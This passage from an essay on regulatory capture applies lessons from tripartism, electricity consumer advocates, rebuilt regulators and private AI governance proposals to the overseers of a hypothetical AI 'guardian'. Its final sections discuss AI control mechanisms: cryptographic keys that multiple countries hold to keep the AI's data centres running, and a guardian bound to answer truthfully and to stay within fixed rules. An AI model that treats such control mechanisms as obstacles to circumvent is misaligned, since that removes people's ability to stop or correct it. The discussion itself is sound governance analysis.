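Public monitors may not care much about the outcome, so another approach is to bring in people who do. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) propose "tripartism", which makes a public interest group a full third party alongside the regulator and the firm. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the other two, and has the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

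Tripartism is meant to let regulators and firms stay close without capture, by having a third party watch them. An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies, by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky, found that regulators were more likely to cooperate with firms, and less likely to prosecute them, when they dealt with few companies in a single industry, kept the same inspectors in regular contact with them, and recruited from the industry. Cooperation can serve the public well, for instance when a firm finds a better way to cut pollution than the one in the rulebook. But the same conditions make capture easier, and remedies for capture such as rotating inspectors also discourage cooperation.

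The third party can act out of self-interest. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental companies could stand up for car buyers, and that flour millers could challenge a cosy deal that kept wheat prices high. For the pathogen exemption, a union of hospital workers might be suitable, since its members would treat the first patients.

Some sympathy between regulator and firm can even be useful. In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, a captured agency gives weight α to the firm's interests and 1 − α to its own mission. These invented payoffs show the effect:

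| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 4 each | Firm 0, agency 5 |
| Firm evades the rules | Firm 5, agency 0 | 2 each |

An agency with no sympathy for the firm (α = 0) is always strict, because strictness earns it 5 rather than 4 if the firm complies and 2 rather than 0 if the firm evades. The firm therefore evades, and each gets 2. Once α is above 0.2, the agency prefers to be flexible with a firm that complies, because 4 is more than 5 × (1 − α). Once α is above 0.4, it also tolerates evasion, because 5 × α is more than 2. When α is between 0.2 and 0.4, the agency is flexible with firms that comply and strict with firms that evade, so a firm that moves first does best to comply.

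Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture", although it would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the public gains. It is a reason not to fill the guardian's overseeing body with people who dislike every firm.

Tripartism makes harmful capture more expensive because the firm must win over every group that could go to court, while its gain from cheating stays the same. The added expense alone would not protect the pathogen exemption. If winning over the overseers costs $200 million and winning over each of five groups costs the same, the total is $1.2 billion, a tenth of what the exemption is worth. It matters more that some campaigners would refuse any offer. If each group has a 30% chance of being led by someone like that, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five is. Leaders who accepted an offer would also face challenges from their members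 and from new groups, as long as their dealings were public.

The main risk is a group that fights everything. Campaigners may gain more support by losing a dramatic fight than by accepting a sensible compromise. John Scholz, a political scientist, studied workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found it less effective where unions were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints, which poor enforcement may have caused.

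Ayres and Braithwaite reply that groups are most combative when officials shut them out. A group without information cannot tell which firms are cheating, so it has reason to attack them all. That is plausible for a union that deals with the same employers every year, but less so for a movement that considers all pathogen research immoral, because no containment data would change its mind. Ayres and Braithwaite's earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), describes the case for the idea as "purely theoretical" and calls for practical trials.

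### Consumer advocates in electricity regulation

American electricity regulation offers something close to a test of whether public advocates help prevent capture. Since the early 1970s, 33 states have created public consumer advocates, who see the utilities' filings, present evidence when a utility asks to raise its prices, and can appeal to the courts. In 2009 a typical office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million.

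*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) describes a 2006 case in Illinois. The utility Commonwealth Edison asked for an 11% return on its shareholders' money, and the regulator's staff recommended 10.19%. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents consumers, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a substantially lower return than the utility wanted. The regulator settled on 10.045%.

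Fremeth and colleagues studied 1,349 price reviews between 1980 and 2007 and found that regulators allowed returns about 0.45 percentage points lower in states with an advocate, compared with an average allowed return of 13.5%. For an average utility, the difference was worth $7.9 million a year, several times an advocate's budget. Utilities in those states were also 14 percentage points less likely to go through a review in any given year, probably because they expected tougher reviews.

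States that create advocates may favour consumers anyway. Fremeth and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between states. They also used the presence of a state ombudsman to predict which states would have an advocate. Ombudsmen handle complaints about government but take no part in electricity cases. This test gave a larger effect of 0.83 points, but it works only if the public mood that produces ombudsmen influences electricity regulators only through advocates, which is doubtful.

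Households benefited mostly at the expense of other customers. Lower returns saved a household about $6 a year, and advocates saved it another $42 by influencing how regulators divided costs between households and businesses. The $42 estimate is shaky because only three states created advocates in the years it covers. Still, it suggests that an advocate for "the public" may fight mainly for the people who matter to the politicians who control it. An advocate chosen by rich countries might accept the pathogen exemption if the laboratories were somewhere else.

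Governments can also abolish an advocate. Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had done so, but Inside Climate News' *Georgia Hasn’t Had a Consumer Advocate for Electric Ratepayers for 18 Years* reports that Georgia stopped funding its advocate in 2008 and abolished the office two years later. Robert Baker, a former member of the state's utility commission, says that utilities had regularly lobbied to cut the office's budget. With the office gone, the commission took a single day to approve charging customers $7.56 billion for nuclear construction, after its staff had settled with the company. A bill to restore the office, at about $1 million a year, failed again in early 2026.

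Opponents of the bill pointed out that the commission already has staff who argue for consumers. Those staff work for the commissioners, and Baker thinks fear of dismissal affects how hard they fight. Household electricity prices in Georgia rose about 50% between 2010 and 2024, while industrial prices rose 15%. That fits Baker's complaint, but an advocate might not have prevented the nuclear plant or its costs.

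### Independent money, publicity and courts

A guardian's founders could avoid Georgia's problem by giving monitors and advocates their own income. At a 4% return, an endowment of $1.25 billion would fund a $50 million office indefinitely. *Regulatory Reform, Capture, and the Regulatory Burden* (2006) argues that independent regulatory bodies tend to reduce the scope for capture. But an endowment that protects an office from punitive budget cuts also prevents cuts that could correct it if it grew lazy or fell under a movement's influence. Fees from the twelve firms would be worse than an endowment because the office would depend on the research it was supposed to question.

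Publication helps only if somebody reads what the overseers publish. American agencies must announce proposed rules and invite comments, and scholars disagree about why this might limit capture. Moss and Carpenter describe one theory in which these procedures let Congress control its agencies. In Steven Croley's theory, they make agencies more independent of Congress by letting campaigners, journalists and watchdogs also follow what the agencies are doing. Firms can afford to watch an agency closely anyway, so open procedures probably help everyone else more.

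News reports can then draw public attention to an issue that had received little. In 1980, after the national press reported on contamination at Love Canal in New York State, Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste sites over the chemical industry's vehement objections. Moss and Carpenter also cite a study which found that lawmakers in the early 20th century were more likely to break with their usual voting patterns after an investigative article on the issue.

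Some of the guardian's findings would be too dangerous to publish, but the overseers could still announce each request for an exemption, who made it, and when they would rule on it.

Courts can overturn a captured decision if its reasoning or evidence is weak. The legal scholar Elizabeth Magill, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, thinks judges with lifetime posts are usually harder to capture than regulators. But a court acts only after a decision, and only if somebody with the right to sue brings a case, so a pathogen may have escaped before the court acts.

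The mandate could prevent exemptions from taking effect until all appeals were over. At 10% interest, a year's delay would cost the twelve firms about $1.1 billion, and it would hold up any vaccines. Opponents could exploit this by appealing every exemption. Judges would also need to question the guardian themselves, or they would see only the evidence the overseers chose to show them.

### Leaving less to win

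An expiry date forces a group to win the same favour repeatedly. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, whose proposals Moss and Carpenter review, argue that regular reviews of old rules can greatly increase what firms must invest in capture. If winning over five overseers costs $200 million, firms pay that once for a permanent exemption, but $800 million over two decades for one that expires every five years. A favour worth $500 million would then no longer justify the expense, though the $12 billion pathogen exemption still would.

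Short exemption terms have drawbacks. Frequent renewals mean that firms deal with overseers more often, which makes it easier for firms to build a reputation for rewarding them. Investors may also hesitate to fund a laboratory that might have to close in five years. To stop an exemption from growing at each renewal, overseers would also need to review the whole exemption, and each addition, as if for the first time.

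The exemption should lapse unless the overseers act, but the guardian's protection should continue by default, because interest groups could otherwise threaten to block its renewal until they got what they wanted.

*Regulatory Reform, Capture, and the Regulatory Burden* also favours market-based instruments, which put a price on harm. Suppose the overseers charged the twelve firms for the expected harm of their work, which is $8 billion at a 10% chance of danger. The firms' gain would fall to $4 billion, and the most they could offer for silence would fall from $3 billion to $1 billion. The firms would then lobby to lower the estimated chance of danger, since each percentage point off it would save them $0.8 billion.

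Giving the guardian a narrow mandate is the most direct way to reduce what anyone can gain by capturing its overseers, because they cannot sell a favour that the guardian will not perform. If the guardian may only prevent catastrophes, lobbying the overseers cannot get anyone its help in designing a drug. The public loses whatever good the guardian would have done outside that mandate. Suppose the guardian's work is worth $1 trillion a year, and a proposed limit would remove 5% of that. The limit is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $50 billion a year of harm from capture.

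Narrow wording also gives firms more reason to influence how terms are defined. A firm that cannot ask for a subsidy may instead ask the overseers to rule that a competitor's product is a catastrophic threat.

### Regulators rebuilt after disasters

Governments have sometimes replaced a failed regulator. Moss and Carpenter cite the end of the Minerals Management Service after the Deepwater Horizon spill and France's decision to replace its medicines regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator. These cases help test how much a new structure can achieve.

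By October 2011, the United States had split the Minerals Management Service's leasing, safety and revenue work among three bodies. The government tightened the rules on controlling wells in 2016, then a new administration relaxed some of them in 2019, as the oil industry wanted. The safety body was still not independent after the split, because all three bodies answered to the same cabinet secretary.

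Japan separated regulation from promotion more fully. In 2012 it closed its nuclear safety agency and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The new authority made power companies apply to restart their reactors under stricter rules. In November 2024 it rejected a reactor for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. But in 2023 it had voted four to one to accept a government plan to let some reactors run for more than 60 years.

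Congress kept the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its system of delegating work to manufacturers, but in December 2020 it gave the agency more control over which Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf. It also introduced penalties for managers who interfered with those employees. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. This time the FAA grounded similar aircraft within a day, and it later limited Boeing's production. Accident investigators still criticised the FAA's oversight of Boeing's manufacturing.

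The oldest case suggests that habits can survive a reorganisation. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where many of the old staff went to work. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new agency's work. The separate structure has not kept politicians from intervening either. In 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to speed up its licensing and dismissed one of its commissioners.

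Nobody can say how these agencies would have behaved without the reforms. According to research that Moss and Carpenter describe, American mine inspectors enforce the rules more aggressively after a well-publicised disaster. Some of the new agencies' strictness may also have been a reaction to disaster, and it may fade as people forget. Japan's record is the most encouraging, since the Tsuruga decision came 13 years after Fukushima.

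### Private overseers who compete for clients

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly to advanced AI. He proposes that the government license several private bodies to oversee AI developers. A developer that chose to join one would have to meet a higher standard of care. In return, the law would protect it from certain lawsuits when customers misused its models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

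Competition among overseeing bodies should discourage waste, and no single body would control the industry. But the developers would be the customers, and they might choose the most lenient overseer. Suppose legal protection is worth $100 million a year to a developer. A strict body requires $60 million of safety work and a lenient one requires $20 million, but their certificates give the same protection. The developer gains $40 million by choosing the strict body and $80 million by choosing the lenient one. If every body required more than $100 million of work, the developer could leave the scheme.

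Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. The government would authorise and oversee the private bodies, but to spot lenient work it would need much of the expertise it was trying to obtain from outside. Developers could also lobby the officials who grant the licences. Assigning overseers at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, would remove the reward for leniency, but also most of the competition that the plan relies on.

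The kind of licensing Ball proposes would improve on the White House accord, which leaves open who may be an auditor. But Ball designed the plan for the transition to advanced AI and expects that a different system may be needed afterwards.

### Shares for the whole world

Bostrom proposes spreading control of an AI company by opening its ownership to investors worldwide, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The company and its home government would each have considerable power, so a group that captured one might still face resistance from the other. Bostrom compares this with a project owned by the American government, which would exclude about 96% of the world's people.

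Wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. Bostrom illustrates how share classes could work by giving some shares one vote and others 1,000. If a company issued a million one-vote shares and a thousand 1,000-vote shares, the second group would make up about 0.1% of its shares but carry half the votes. Ordinary shareholders also often leave voting to fund managers, three of which control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies.

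Shareholders are also an interest group. Suppose the AI company itself held the $12 billion pathogen exemption. If everyone in the world owned an equal share, each person would gain $1.50 and face an expected loss of $1, so the owners' interests would match the public's. But the richest 1% own almost half the world's wealth. Someone with 1% of the company would gain $120 million and face the same expected loss of $1, leaving aside the risk of dying in a pandemic.

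Bostrom wants political and business elites to invest in the company because they would then defend it against seizure by a government. The same investments could make officials reluctant to regulate it. Bostrom also thinks that fast progress may require unusually close links between the company and the government, such as regular meetings or officials working inside the company. Those links would help the government keep up, but they would also make cultural capture more likely.

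To guard against seizure by the home government, Bostrom suggests a mechanism that does not depend on shares. Several countries could hold cryptographic keys, and the company's data centres would keep running only while enough of those countries sent signed messages. A large enough group could stop the AI by withholding its messages, but no country could do so alone.

### What still works with one guardian

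Ball's plan would not carry over to a single guardian, because there would be only one AI to oversee and no developers choosing between overseers. Foreign shareholders could still vote, but they could not take their money to a rival guardian. Bostrom intends the shareholder model mainly for the period before full superintelligence.

Monitors, advocates and courts could still be useful, because people can compete with one another even if there is only one AI. Each would need to question the guardian directly, and the guardian would have to answer truthfully regardless of what the overseers told it. Otherwise, six monitors would all be reading the same edited report. They would also share any mistake the guardian made, much as monitors from the same field tend to miss the same things.

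Expiry dates, publication duties and a narrow mandate would work best if the guardian applied them itself. It could treat an expired exemption as void, announce every request and refuse orders outside its mandate. In most cases it would only have to check a date or a list, without judging whether its overseers were captured. A court would still have to settle disputed definitions.

The guardian would therefore have to obey its overseers only within rules they could not change. Somebody would still need the power to change those rules, since the founders could not foresee everything, and interest groups would target whoever held it. Bostrom's system of keys could be adapted to control amendments. If 30 countries held keys and any amendment needed 20 signatures, a group seeking a looser mandate would have to win over 20 governments. But any 11 governments could then block an amendment that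 the world badly needed.
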